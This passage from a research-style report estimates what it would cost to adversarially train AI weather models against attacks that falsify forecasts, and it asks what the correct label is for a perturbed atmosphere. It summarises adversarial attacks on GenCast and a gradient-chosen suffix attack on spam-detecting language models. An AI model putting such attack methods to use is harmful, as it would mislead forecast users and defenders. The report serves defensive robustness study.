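| Ordinary | 94.8% | 0.0% | 1 |
| Mądry and colleagues, seven steps | 87.1% | 44.0% | about 7 |
| Shafahi and colleagues, "free" | 86.1% | 41.5% | about 1 |
| Wong and colleagues, single step | 83.3% | 43.2% | about 2 |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, ten steps | 93.7% | 73.7% | about 9 |

Under these attacks the free method does not match seven-step training, although it did in its developers' own tests. The single-step network comes closer to the seven-step network and is smaller than the other two.

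The 2024 network from Bartoldson and colleagues still led the leaderboard in April 2026. One challenger, MeanSparse, modifies the same network after training and first scored 75.3%, but scored only 73.1% under stronger attacks. Progress on CIFAR-10 therefore seems to have stalled for about two years.

Before that, clean and robust accuracy had risen together. The leading network is only about one point less accurate on clean images than the ordinary network in the table. This comparison somewhat understates the loss, because the leading network is much larger and the best undefended classifiers now get nearly 100% of CIFAR-10 right. Even so, the loss of about 8 points that Mądry and colleagues saw can be reduced.

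Much of the improvement came from extra data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and the leading network also trained on 300 million artificial ones, which Bartoldson and colleagues produced with generative models. Two other RobustBench entries show the effect more directly, because they use the same training method on networks of similar size. The one trained with 20 million artificial images has 92.2% clean and 67.7% robust accuracy, compared with 85.3% and 57.1% for the one trained without them.

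The gap between clean and robust accuracy is larger on harder tasks. CIFAR-100 has the same kind of images as CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes. The leading network on RobustBench for CIFAR-100 trained on 50 million artificial images and reaches 75.2% accuracy on clean images and 42.7% robust accuracy.

ImageNet is the closest of these tests to a large practical problem. At a cap of 4/255, the best robust accuracy on the leaderboard was about 60% in mid-2024, nearly double the 31.8% that Shafahi and colleagues had reached with the free method five years earlier. Newer network designs contributed to the gain. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023), Singh, Croce and Hein noted that researchers had studied adversarial training mostly on small images and older designs. They set new records with a training scheme that worked across several modern designs, including transformers. Pangu-Weather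 also uses a transformer, but these results are for image classification, not weather forecasting.

### What more computing buys

Bartoldson and colleagues also tried to predict how far larger networks and more data could raise robustness. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million artificial images, and fitted the results to a formula. For data of perfect quality it reads

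$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where *L* is a loss that counts errors on both clean and attacked images, *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training images. The other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data set grow. The last term, *E*, stays however much the developer spends.

The formula helped decide how to divide a fixed amount of computing between network size and training images. It implied that the previous record holder was too large for the number of images it was trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same total computing to train a network less than a third as large on more images, and gained about one point of robust accuracy.

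Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%, and that reaching the human level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is nearly a billion times as many as their largest training run, which used a little over 10²¹. An extrapolation this long can't be precise, but the goal would still be out of reach if the estimate were a thousand times too high. They concluded that further progress needs better algorithms and network designs.

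Results for text differ from those for images. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) examines spam-detecting language models of several sizes that receive adversarial training only after their ordinary training. The computing needed to cut the attacker's success rate to 10%, while losing no more than 2 points of clean accuracy, grew more slowly than model size *N*, roughly as *N* to the power 0.60. As a share of the computing for the original training, it fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

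These percentages are tiny compared with the factor of 9 for CIFAR-10, mainly because the developer runs attack steps only during a short final stage. Spam detection is also a yes-or-no decision, and a harder task might need a larger share. No model of any size met the target after training against a weaker attack. Still, the result is evidence against the assumption that defending a larger model takes proportionally more compute.

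### Conditions to check for forecasting

Even for images, a small change can alter the right answer, contrary to what adversarial training assumes. Bartoldson and colleagues had three team members and the language model GPT-4 examine the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best network. They judged that 727 of these, or about 7% of the whole test set, no longer fitted their label. Some clearly showed a different object. The developer of a weather model would need to know that the original forecast is still right after the change, or be able to work out the new one. Otherwise the training could teach the model to ignore differences that matter. A classifier's internal scores can also shift without changing the class it chooses, whereas any shift in a temperature forecast changes the error.

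The *K* + 1 rule assumes that one call to the network produces the whole prediction. A 15-day forecast may take 60 calls, and a diffusion model makes many more. If the developer has to attack the complete forecast, every attack step must run forwards and backwards through all these calls. The compute multiplier would stay near *K* + 1 only if attacks on a single forecast step were enough to protect a long rollout.

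Extra training data was easy to get for CIFAR-10, because a generative model can produce millions of small pictures. Weather records cover only one history of the atmosphere. ERA5 contains about 386,000 hourly states for 1979 to 2022, and neighbouring hours are very similar. Each state holds far more information than a small photograph, which may partly make up for this. A developer would have to test whether that is enough, or whether simulated weather could supply the rest with a reasonable amount of computing.

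## What would it cost to adversarially train a large forecasting model?

Imgrund and colleagues called adversarial training "likely prohibitively expensive" for weather models because ordinary training already takes so much computing. They gave no estimate and ran no experiment. They suggested that developers instead test new models against attacks like theirs. Nobody seems to have published an adversarial training run on a global weather model since, so any figure has to be an estimate.

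The cost of adversarial training is the cost of ordinary training multiplied by a factor that depends on the search for harmful perturbations. That factor can be as low as 2, or about 400 if the developer runs the full GenCast attack on every training example. The cost can fairly be called prohibitive for the full attack on a high-resolution model, but not for the shorter attacks that developers of image classifiers normally train with. Nobody knows how well those shorter attacks would protect a forecast.

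### What ordinary training costs

Developers usually state a training budget in chip-days, meaning one processor running for one day. Most of the figures below come from two papers on low-cost models, *U-Cast* (Rühling Cachay, Watson-Parris and Yu, 2026) and *Otter Weather* (Diaconu, Markou and colleagues, 2026). Both compare their own model's training budget with those of earlier systems. *Learning to Advect* (Pereira, Gaudreault and colleagues, 2026), by the developers of the Canadian model PARADIS, reports that model's budget as 0.35 GPU-years.

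| Model | Forecast | Grid | Training budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet 3 | Ensemble | 0.25° | over 3,328 H100-days |
| FGN (Google DeepMind) | Ensemble | 0.25° | 490 TPU-days for each of four networks |
| GraphCast | Single | 0.25° | 1,344 A100-days (converted) |
| AIFS-CRPS (ECMWF) | Ensemble | 0.25° | 896 H100-days |
| GenCast | Ensemble | 0.25° | 160 TPU-days |
| PARADIS | Single | 0.25° | about 128 H100-days |
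| ArchesWeatherGen | Ensemble | 1.5° | 45 V100-days |
| U-Cast | Ensemble | 1.5° | 8.2 H200-days |
| ArchesWeather | Single | 1.5° | 5 A100-days |
| Otter | Single | 1.5° | under 3.5 A100-days |

The V100, A100, H100 and H200 are NVIDIA processors, from oldest to newest, and TPUs are Google's chips. Each type does a different amount of computing in a day, so the table gives only a rough ranking. Rühling Cachay and colleagues estimate that one H200 is equivalent to about 2.5 A100s, which would put U-Cast at about 20 A100-days.

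GenCast took less compute to train than its reputation might lead you to expect. Google trained it on 32 TPUs for three and a half days at one-degree resolution, then for another day and a half at quarter-degree resolution. FourCastNet 3 took far more because its developers generated 16 forecasts for every training update to compute the CRPS. The table's figure for FourCastNet 3 leaves out two later rounds of fine-tuning.

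The models that take the least compute to train come close to those that take the most on standard scores. On the usual 1.5-degree benchmark, Rühling Cachay and colleagues found that a set of four U-Cast networks, which took 11.8 H200-days to train, was on average 0.2% better than GenCast on the CRPS. Diaconu and colleagues reported that a larger ensemble version of Otter, which took 29 A100-days, beat GenCast by 2.2%. These results weaken the argument that forecasting models take too much compute to train several times.

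But the cheap models also do less. A 1.5-degree grid has 29,040 points, while a quarter-degree grid has over a million. Neither U-Cast nor Otter forecasts rain, which was the easiest variable to falsify in GenCast. U-Cast also shows errors near the poles, and its forecasts become unstable after about 20 days. A weather service that needs fine detail would have to start from one of the larger budgets. PARADIS has the smallest of these, and its 2020 errors for the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, a standard measure, were lower than GraphCast's up to five days ahead.

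### How many network calls the attack adds

With *K* attack steps on a forecast that has *T* time steps and *D* network calls per time step, the *K* + 1 rule for image classifiers becomes

$$\frac{\text{cost of adversarial training}}{\text{cost of ordinary training}} \approx 1 + K\,T\,D.$$

Imgrund and colleagues attacked GenCast using 50 attack steps. Each ran through four 12-hour forecast steps, with two denoising calls per forecast step instead of the usual 40. Each altered analysis therefore required 50 × 4 × 2 = 400 calls with gradients. GenCast's ordinary training uses one call per example, so running this attack on every training example would make training take about 401 times as much computation. With all 40 denoising calls per forecast step, the factor would be 8,001.

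A single attack step through a single call only doubles the cost. Ten such steps multiply it by 11.

The count of 401 is slightly too high because it treats a call in the search as equal to a call in training. Skipping the weight gradients in the search, as Bartoldson and colleagues do in their count of operations, would lower the factor to about 268. They assume that the backward pass adds 100% to the forward pass, and a small benchmark by Pereira and colleagues suggests this is reasonable. The benchmark timed the part of PARADIS that moves features along the wind, without its trainable layers, and the backward pass took 61% to 90% as long as the forward pass.

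Chaining calls together could also make each one slower. We can check this with PARADIS, which was trained first on single six-hour steps and then on rollouts. The first stage took 0.30 GPU-years for 260,000 updates. The second took 0.05 GPU-years for 1,000 updates at each of six rollout lengths, from two calls to 12, or 42,000 calls in total per example in a batch. If the batch size stayed the same, each call in a rollout took about 3% more GPU time than a single call, though rounding in the published figures means this could be off by at least 10%. A similar calculation for the ensemble version of Otter gives about 50% more. Counting calls is therefore good enough for this kind of estimate.

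Some models trained on the CRPS, such as AIFS-CRPS, produce two forecasts for every training update, so an ordinary update already takes two calls. Attacking both forecasts also takes twice as many calls as attacking one, so the ratio of adversarial to ordinary training calls doesn't grow with the size of the ensemble.

### Memory

Memory is also a constraint. To calculate a gradient, the computer has to keep the intermediate results of the forward pass until the backward pass has used them, and in a chain of calls it has to keep them for every call. The GenCast attack runs through eight calls at a time, so these results take up about eight times as much memory as in ordinary training. A two-day forecast with the full 40 denoising calls per step would need 160 times as much as ordinary training.

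Eight calls is within the normal range for models that aren't based on diffusion. Pereira and colleagues calculated gradients through up to 12 chained calls of PARADIS, at quarter-degree resolution, on 16 processors. Diaconu and colleagues did the same with Otter on a single processor. Their figures imply they processed one example per update at this stage, down from 16 earlier, which is a common way to fit a long chain in memory.

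A developer can also save memory by doing more computation. The computer stores only the weather state between model calls and repeats each forward pass when the backward pass reaches it. A one-degree GenCast state has over 5 million values and takes up about 20 megabytes at ordinary precision, so 160 saved states would need only about 3 gigabytes. At a quarter of a degree, they would need about 50 gigabytes, well over half the memory of an 80-gigabyte A100, the GPU that Diaconu and colleagues used.

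Repeating the forward pass increases the computation for each call in the search by half, which cancels the reduction from skipping the weight gradients. The figure of 401 is therefore about right for a developer who has to save memory this way. Limited memory makes adversarial training slower and may require more processors, but doesn't rule it out.

### What the bill comes to

The next table multiplies five of the training budgets by the factors for three attacks. In the two middle columns, the attack covers one forecast step (one denoising call for GenCast). In the last column, it covers a two-day forecast, with two denoising calls per step for GenCast, as in the published attack.

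| Model | Ordinary training | 1 attack step, one call | 10 attack steps, one call | 50 attack steps, two-day forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS-CRPS (H100-days) | 896 | 1,792 | 9,856 | 359,000 |
| GenCast (TPU-days) | 160 | 320 | 1,760 | 64,000 |
| PARADIS (H100-days) | 128 | 256 | 1,408 | 51,000 |
| ArchesWeather (A100-days) | 5 | 10 | 55 | 505 |
| Otter (A100-days) | 3.5 | 7 | 39 | 1,400 |

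Training GenCast against the full attack would take five and a half years on the 32 TPUs Google used, instead of five days. Training AIFS-CRPS against the same attack would take nearly eight years on ECMWF's 128 GPUs. Using more chips would shorten the training time but wouldn't lower the total cost. No weather service would approve this for a method that might also make its forecasts worse, so Imgrund and colleagues are right if they meant training against their own attack from start to finish.

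Their judgement doesn't hold for the shorter attacks. On the same chips, GenCast's training would take ten days with one attack step and 55 days with ten. AIFS-CRPS would take 14 and 77 days. These are large amounts of computing, but an organisation that could do the original run could do the one-step version without much difficulty. GenCast's one-step training would take 320 TPU-days in total, less than Google DeepMind used for one of FGN's four networks, though the two used different versions of the chip.

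Adversarial training would take less compute for small models. Ten attack steps on ArchesWeather would take 55 A100-days, or a week on eight processors, which many university groups could manage. Even the full 50-step attack on Otter would take about 1,400 A100-days, roughly the same as GraphCast's ordinary training. ArchesWeather would need only about 500 because it advances the weather by 24 hours at a time, so a two-day forecast takes two calls instead of Otter's eight. The length of the time step therefore substantially affects how much compute a defence needs, although developers choose it for other reasons.

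A mid-range option, ten attack steps through the whole two-day GenCast forecast, would multiply the training compute by 81, to about 13,000 TPU-days. With ten times as many chips as Google used, training would take about six weeks. Almost no one outside the largest companies could run this experiment, and it would be expensive even for them.

### Would the cheaper attacks be enough?

The low estimates are useful only if training against a short attack also protects against a long one, and there is some reason to doubt that it does. When Imgrund and colleagues replaced their two-call approximation with the single denoising call used in GenCast's training, the attack kept 59% of its effect on wind, 72% on temperature and 34% on rain. The search then needed half as many calls, which would reduce the training factor from 401 to 201. A developer who used this shortcut would be training against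 clearly weaker perturbations, especially for rain. This variant still ran through all four forecast steps. Cutting the forecast to a single step would save more, but training would then leave out how a perturbation grows from one step to the next.

An attack used for training doesn't have to be as thorough as one meant to cause harm. Mądry and colleagues trained their image classifier with seven attack steps, and it kept most of its robustness when they tested it with more. Nobody has done the equivalent test on a weather model. Training Otter or ArchesWeather with ten attack steps on a single model call, then attacking it with 50 steps through a two-day forecast, would take little compute. If the model failed, that would be strong evidence that the low figures in the table are for training too weak to protect a model from stronger attacks.

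Each search in the GenCast study targeted one false event at one place, such as high wind in one city, but an attacker can pick any place and variable. A model that has learned to resist false wind in Leipzig may still forecast false rain in Los Angeles. The developer could instead search for the perturbation that raises the error over the whole globe, as the standard method does, but this may miss perturbations that do great harm in one small area. Covering many separate targets might take more passes through the data, and the formula doesn't include those extra passes.

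Imgrund and colleagues tested 1,500 combinations of target and noise level on a server with four GPUs. They cut the number to 200 for tests of simplified versions of the attack because their computing power was limited. The weather record from 1979 to 2019 gives about 60,000 training examples at six-hour intervals, so a single pass through it would take 40 times as many attacks as their main experiment. Rühling Cachay and colleagues made 100 passes in the first stage of training U-Cast.

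A developer will probably also need more than one training run. Adversarial training adds settings, including the attack budget and the number and size of the attack steps, and nobody has published values that work for weather. A robust model may also need a larger network, as Mądry and colleagues' classifiers did, which would increase the computation needed even before the multiplier applies. Extra runs and a larger network could easily double or triple the figures in the table. That would matter little for Otter, but for AIFS-CRPS with ten attack steps it would mean most of a year on 128 processors.

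### Why language models look so much cheaper

Published costs for language models are several orders of magnitude lower. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) describes adversarially training language models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights on simple classification tasks, such as recognising spam. The attacker used gradients to choose ten meaningless words or word fragments and added them to the end of a text.

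The researchers started from models that had already learned the task. In each round, they attacked 200 new texts, added the altered texts to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and from unaltered data. After five rounds, the attack's success rate on several tasks had dropped from above 90% to below 20%. Accuracy on unaltered texts usually stayed the same or improved.

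In one family of models, adversarial training on the spam task cut an attack's success rate from 50% to less than 10%, using only 0.001% as much computation as the original training. At first sight, this makes a factor of 401, or even 2, look far too high.

The 0.001% figure can't be applied to weather models, because their original training is much smaller. The language models in this family were trained on about 300 billion words and word fragments. PARADIS, in its main training stage, made 260,000 updates on 16 forecasts each, or about 4.2 million network calls. Of those, 0.001% is 42 calls, too few for a single 50-step attack, even one that covers only one forecast step.

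The number of attacked examples is a more useful comparison. Howe and colleagues had generated 1,000 after five rounds. PARADIS would need about 400,000 calls to attack 1,000 weather states with 50 steps through a two-day forecast and then train on each once. That is 10% of the computing for its main training stage, or about 11 H100-days, compared with 51,000 for attacking every example throughout training. Most of this difference comes from how many examples the developer attacks, and less of it from how thoroughly the developer attacks each one.

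We don't know whether 1,000 attacked states would help. The attacker of a spam filter controls only ten positions in a text, whereas a one-degree weather state has millions of values that could be changed, and the model has to get all of its output right. The same number of examples would probably not be enough. Even so, the calculation shows that a serious test on a quarter-degree model need not cost more than the model itself did.

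Larger language models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training than small ones to reach the same robustness, but more computing in total, because each call to the model took more computing. Weather models may follow the same pattern, in which case a larger model would need more total computing for adversarial training, even if it needed fewer attacked examples.

Howe and colleagues also found that, at every model size they studied, an attacker could respond to a doubling of the defender's computing with less than a doubling of their own and succeed just as often. This is a problem for weather services because attacks already need so little computing. The 400 calls of the GenCast attack, with their backward passes, take less computing than one ordinary 15-day GenCast forecast, which needs 30 time steps of 40 calls each. An attacker could search ten times as hard with the computing needed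 for a small ensemble, while a defender who matched this on every training example would need ten times as much computing for all the searches in training. The attacker's advantage did shrink as the language models grew, which is the one encouraging sign in those results.

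## What is the right forecast for a slightly altered atmosphere?

Adversarial training needs a correct answer for every altered input, and nobody has one for weather. A slightly altered picture still fits its old label, but a slightly altered atmosphere may produce different weather. Using more attack steps doesn't solve this problem. If the developer reuses the recorded outcome anyway, the network learns to ignore some differences that matter. The evidence so far suggests that the attack on GenCast mostly exploits faults in the model rather than the atmosphere's true sensitivity to small changes, but nobody has published the physics-based check that would settle the question.

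### Two losses

Write *M*(*x*) for the weather that really follows from the state *x*. The recorded outcome is then *y* = *M*(*x*), leaving aside errors in the record. With squared error, the usual form of adversarial training minimises

$$L_{\text{fixed}}=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big\|f_\theta(x+\delta)-y\big\|^2,$$

while a physically correct version would minimise

$$L_{\text{true}}=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big\|f_\theta(x+\delta)-M(x+\delta)\big\|^2.$$

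The difference between the altered forecast and the old outcome has two parts:

$$f_\theta(x+\delta)-y=\big[f_\theta(x+\delta)-M(x+\delta)\big]+\big[M(x+\delta)-M(x)\big].$$

The first bracket is the network's error, and the second is a real change in the weather. A perfect network, with *f* = *M*, makes the first bracket zero for every δ, so its true loss is zero. Its fixed-label loss is the largest value of ‖*M*(*x*+δ) − *y*‖² within the budget, which is above zero if any allowed δ changes the weather. Training on the fixed label would therefore move the weights away from their perfect values. The search for δ would also concentrate on the changes to which the atmosphere responds most.

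Suppose that an extra 0.1 °C at one place in the analysis would make tomorrow 0.3 °C warmer there. Measured against the fixed label, a network that correctly forecasts the extra warmth has an error of 0.3 °C, while a network that ignores it gets a perfect score despite being 0.3 °C too cold.

The unaltered training data counteract this effect, because the network must still distinguish thousands of analyses that led to different weather. They counteract it least for patterns that vary little in the record, where the attack budget is comparable to the natural variation. The fixed label does no harm when the real atmosphere would damp out the change, because *M*(*x*+δ) is then close to *y* and the two losses are nearly equal.

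### How fast small differences grow

Errors the size of those in today's analyses grow roughly exponentially, at a rate that doesn't depend on their size. Much smaller errors grow far faster at first. Thunderstorm clouds amplify them until, within 6 to 12 hours, two forecasts have entirely different clouds. Gravity waves then carry the differences outwards, and after about two weeks even planet-wide patterns differ. Edward Lorenz described this limit on prediction in 1969, and meteorologists who use the term "butterfly effect" strictly mean this fast growth from tiny errors.

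*Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2023) compares Pangu-Weather with ICON, a German physics-based model. Both models started from the atmosphere of 26 June 2021, when strong thunderstorms were developing over North America. Selz and Craig changed this starting state by amounts either as large as ECMWF's estimate of its own analysis error or a thousand times smaller. They then measured how much the forecast winds at jet-stream height differed after three days.

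When the starting differences were as large as today's starting errors, the models roughly agreed. The typical wind difference about doubled in ICON and grew by half in Pangu-Weather. When the starting differences were tiny, it grew several hundredfold in ICON but less than doubled in Pangu-Weather. Selz and Craig concluded that someone relying on Pangu-Weather would wrongly infer that the atmosphere is predictable without limit. They also estimated that the fast kind of growth takes over once the starting error falls to 10–20% of its current level. The GenCast attack's budget is below that range, at about 7% of the background error on the more likely reading.

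Other AI models share Pangu-Weather's fault. Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), tested six, including GenCast, GraphCast and a later version of FourCastNet. None reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. In some, small errors did not grow fast. In others, the growth came from numerical noise, and for some models the result depended on whether they ran on a GPU or a CPU.

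These models therefore respond too little to tiny random changes, but attackers can find small changes that provoke too strong a response. Fixed-label training weakens the response in both cases, so it might fix the overreaction to attacks but worsen the underreaction to random changes.

Ensemble models do better on a related test, which measures how fast an ensemble's forecasts spread apart. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared 50-member ensembles from GenCast, AIFS ENS, FourCastNet 3 and NeuralGCM with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. NeuralGCM is a hybrid that solves physical equations for the large-scale flow and uses a neural network for the rest. At scales of 4,000 km and above, the forecasts in all four ensembles spread apart at a realistic rate. At about 400 km, NeuralGCM started with too little spread and never caught up,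 while the other three had realistic spread throughout. *Good Forecast, Missing Physics* (2026) also finds realistic spread in GenCast at large scales, but reports unphysical behaviour below about 400 km.

However, the forecasts in these AI ensembles differ because of random draws inside the model. Even if those draws produce the right spread, the model can still respond wrongly to an altered input.

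### Why the butterfly effect is missing

In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trace the missing butterfly effect to the training data. ERA5 leaves out small, fast processes, and most models learn from states 6 to 24 hours apart. They tested this explanation on a set of equations called Lorenz 96, in which 8 slow variables stand for large-scale weather and 256 fast ones for small-scale processes. They trained 12 networks of the same design on data with different amounts of detail. The network trained on the least detailed data forecast the slow variables well but had no butterfly effect. The network trained on the fully detailed data had an effect very like it, but its forecasts were about seven times worse.

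Pangu-Weather showed the same trade-off. It comes in four versions, with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. As the step became shorter, the growth of tiny differences became more like that in ICON, but the range of useful forecasts fell from 9.3 days to 2.0. Part of this fall may be due to accumulated error, because the one-hour version has to run 24 times to cover a day and each run adds some error.

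If the explanation is right, a network with the atmosphere's full sensitivity might make worse forecasts. The true loss would then be a poor target even if someone could compute it. Also, many real atmospheres fit the same grid values, because the grid leaves out the small scales, and each would develop differently. The right answer is therefore a range of outcomes rather than a single *M*(*x*+δ), and a small change to the analysis might shift that range only slightly.

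When a tiny change only makes clouds form in different places, repeated forecasts scatter in all directions and their average hardly moves. An attacker needs the forecasts to move together towards one chosen event. The attack on GenCast achieved this, raising the median of five wind forecasts by 30.7 m/s.

The size of the response is also hard to explain by the growth of random differences. In ICON, differences one-thousandth the size of today's analysis error grew to about half that error within three days, and differences as large as the error grew to about twice its size. A random change of 7% would presumably grow to between half and twice the error. For comparison, three-day forecasts from both models had typical errors of under 5 m/s in the west-east wind at jet-stream height.

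### The worst case, as meteorologists compute it

An attacker chooses a change deliberately, so it is fairer to compare it with the changes to which the real atmosphere responds most than with random ones. Small changes at each grid point can still matter when they are coordinated, because their effects add up, whereas the effects of random changes mostly cancel.

Meteorologists were searching for harmful changes of this kind long before anyone attacked a neural network. For a small enough δ, the real evolution is approximately linear:

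$$M(x+\delta)\approx M(x)+J\delta,$$

where *J* is the matrix of derivatives of the final state with respect to the starting state. The leading singular vector is the δ of a given size that makes ‖*J*δ‖ largest. Its singular value *s* is the factor by which it grows. Researchers often measure size by energy, which lets them combine wind and temperature in one number. Under the fixed label, a perfect network would have a loss of about (ε*s*)², and the perturbation behind that loss would be the leading singular vector itself.

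The linear approximation fails once the differences become large. A conditional nonlinear optimal perturbation avoids it by using the full model:

$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big\|M(x+\delta)-M(x)\big\|.$$

This is the inner problem of adversarial training, with a physics-based model in place of the network. Researchers use it in predictability studies, for instance to find which errors in the analysis would most harm the forecast of a particular storm, and therefore where extra measurements would help.

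Selz and Craig mention that ECMWF adds singular vectors to the starting states of its physics-based ensemble. Each altered state then produces its own forecast, whereas fixed-label adversarial training would teach the network to give the same forecast for all of them.

ECMWF routinely computes a linear, untargeted version of adversarial perturbations, which also weakens a claim in the white paper for Destination Earth. Mahendran and colleagues argue there that crafting adversarial perturbations for physics-based models is too slow and expensive for such attacks to be feasible. That may still be true of precisely targeted attacks.

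Singular vectors also show the limits of any training as a defence. If an attacker alters the analysis in a way that would have changed the weather, even a perfect model would get the forecast wrong, because it would correctly predict what follows from the altered state. Only better protection of the data could prevent this.

### Gradient studies and longer forecasts

Changes that strongly affect a forecast are easier to find with a neural network, because software can compute its gradients directly. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite work by Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim, who used an AI model's gradients repeatedly to study how far ahead the 2021 Pacific Northwest heat wave was predictable. The two later published *Atmospheric predictability beyond 30 days with machine learning* (2026). Their method resembles an adversarial attack, but it searches for a change to the analysis that improves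 the forecast. Such a change may correct a real error in the analysis, or it may only compensate for an error in the network.

There are two further reasons for caution about a 30-day horizon. A model without the butterfly effect makes the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. And AI models often become unstable in forecasts longer than about 15 days, according to Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*

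In October 2026, several outlets reported on a new method that makes useful forecasts up to six weeks ahead. It doesn't show that small differences matter less than meteorologists think, which would make the fixed label safer, although *New weather model may finally offer a reliable six-week forecast* (Paul, 2026) presents the work as a challenge to 50 years of chaos theory. The method corrects systematic errors in the output of existing models, according to Alto Adige's *Con l'IA possibili le previsioni meteo fino a 6 settimane*, which credits a group led by Microsoft Research, the University of Toronto and MIT. It predicts whether a whole week will be warmer or wetter than normal, and weekly averages can remain partly predictable long after the weather on a given day no longer is. Judah Cohen, who coordinated the research with Lester Mackey, calls the method's accuracy "modest" in CBS News'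 *MIT researchers use AI to improve weather forecasts*.

Another proposal puts the ultimate limit of weather prediction at about 129 days. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Identify a Surprising 129-Day Limit for Predicting the Weather* explains that this assumes perfect knowledge of the starting state and the physical laws, so a developer can learn little from it about the errors in a working forecast. Wei Zhang, the proposal's lead author, argues that nobody has any experience of how errors smaller than today's behave. He overlooks simulations such as those with ICON, but he has a point about observation, because the atmosphere runs only once and nobody can observe *M*(*x*+δ). Every estimate of it therefore depends on a model.

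### Telling faults from real sensitivity

Mahendran and colleagues propose training on a δ only where the model overreacts, so that *f*(*x*+δ) is far from *f*(*x*) while *M*(*x*+δ) is close to *M*(*x*). The old label is then nearly right, which in principle deals with the fixed-label problem. They still expect some loss of performance and call the trade-off between performance and security "potentially unsolvable". They don't explain how a developer would identify the right perturbations.

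In *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026) study whether small changes to the atmosphere could prevent extreme rain. A change that only fools the model is useless for this purpose, so they needed a way to recognise such changes. They took all 219 cases of rain in 2022 that exceeded the GenCast study's threshold for extreme events. For each, they altered temperature and wind in one of the two states that GenCast takes as input and tried to reduce the rain it forecast for 12 hours later.

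They compared two methods. The first was the published attack on GenCast, with a budget of 0.07 in normalised units. This followed the original code, which supports the larger of the two readings of the 0.25% cap. The second method steers GenCast's denoising towards less rain, so that the altered state stays close to one GenCast might have produced on its own. The attack removed 95% of the rain in the target area. The steering method, at a strong setting, removed 80%, and its average effect on forecasts elsewhere was about one-fiftieth of the attack's.

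Ueyama and colleagues then applied three tests of physical plausibility:

- **Height:** Extreme rain of this kind forms mainly in the lower and middle troposphere. The steered changes were largest there, while the attack's were largest higher up.
- **Internal state:** The steered changes kept GenCast's internal values close to those it produces for real weather. The attack pushed them away, including outside the target area.
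- **Transfer:** In maps of three events, the researchers fed the altered states to GraphCast. The steered changes reduced the rain in India and Brazil and partly in Japan. The attack's changes worked in India and Brazil but not well enough in Japan.

The steered method also shifted rain into neighbouring areas, whereas under the attack the rain almost vanished, most clearly in India and Mozambique.

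The test of height is the most convincing of the three because it rests on knowledge from outside the model, although conditions high up do have some influence on rain. The test of internal state favours the steered method because that method works by staying close to what is normal for GenCast. Transfer is weak evidence because GenCast and GraphCast were both trained on ERA5 and may share faults, and the attack also passed this test in two of the three examples.

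The steered changes were also smaller than the attack's changes, but they removed most of the rain. Either the real atmosphere is this easy to steer, or GenCast has faults that all three tests miss. A developer using these tests to choose training examples could discard the steered changes because they passed as plausible, and train on the attack's changes with the old label. Some faults would then remain in the model.

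### Relabelling with a physics-based model

A developer could instead run a physics-based model *N* from the altered state and use its forecast as the new label. Sidik (2023), in *AI Meets Its Match*, mentions the related idea of generating extra training data to teach AI models the butterfly effect.

Using *N*(*x*+δ) directly would also teach the network the errors of the physics-based model. It would be better to run the model twice and add only the difference to the recorded outcome:

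$$\tilde{y}=y+\big[N(x+\delta)-N(x)\big].$$

Errors common to both runs cancel, so if *N* is 1 °C too cold over Spain with or without the change, the new label doesn't have that bias. Any error in how *N* responds to the change remains. Selz and Craig ran ICON with grid spacings of 20 km and 2.5 km, and after three days the wind difference that had grown from tiny starting differences was only about half as large in the coarser version. Thunderstorms also add randomness, so the difference between a single pair of runs may mostly reflect where the clouds happened to form. The developer would need to average several pairs to find the part of the response that δ reliably causes.

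Preparing the altered state is also difficult. Ueyama and colleagues didn't try their changes in a physics-based model, partly because such models need a starting state in which wind, pressure and temperature balance one another. An unbalanced change may quickly die away in the model. If it would also die away in the real atmosphere, the old label is correct. But converting the state to another model's grid and variables could also destroy the change, and the developer would have to rule that out.

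The compute required depends mostly on how many states the developer relabels. Selz and Craig used 2,900 processor-core hours for a three-day ICON experiment at 20 km, compared with 16 for Pangu-Weather. If the experiment had at least five forecasts, as their 2.5 km one did, ICON needs at most about 193 core-hours per simulated day. The table applies this rate to one pair of runs per state. In the last row, the runs from unaltered states add little compute because the same states recur throughout training.

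| Task | Simulated days | Core-hours at 20 km |
|---|---|---|
| Check the GenCast attack at 100 cities, two days ahead | 400 | up to 77,000 |
| Relabel 1,000 attacked states, two days ahead | 4,000 | up to 770,000 |
| Relabel every example in PARADIS's main training stage, six hours ahead | about 1 million | up to 200 million |

Almost no one has enough computing power to relabel every training example. Relabelling 1,000 states at a coarser resolution would take less than the 1.3 million core-hours that Selz and Craig used for their single experiment at 2.5 km, but relabelling them at 2.5 km would take more than 300 million core-hours.

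The check on the GenCast attack should come first, and it would take less than a month on one 128-core server. If ICON's forecasts barely change when it starts from the altered analyses, the old label is nearly right for this attack and the developer can train without relabelling.

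## How much forecast accuracy would be lost?

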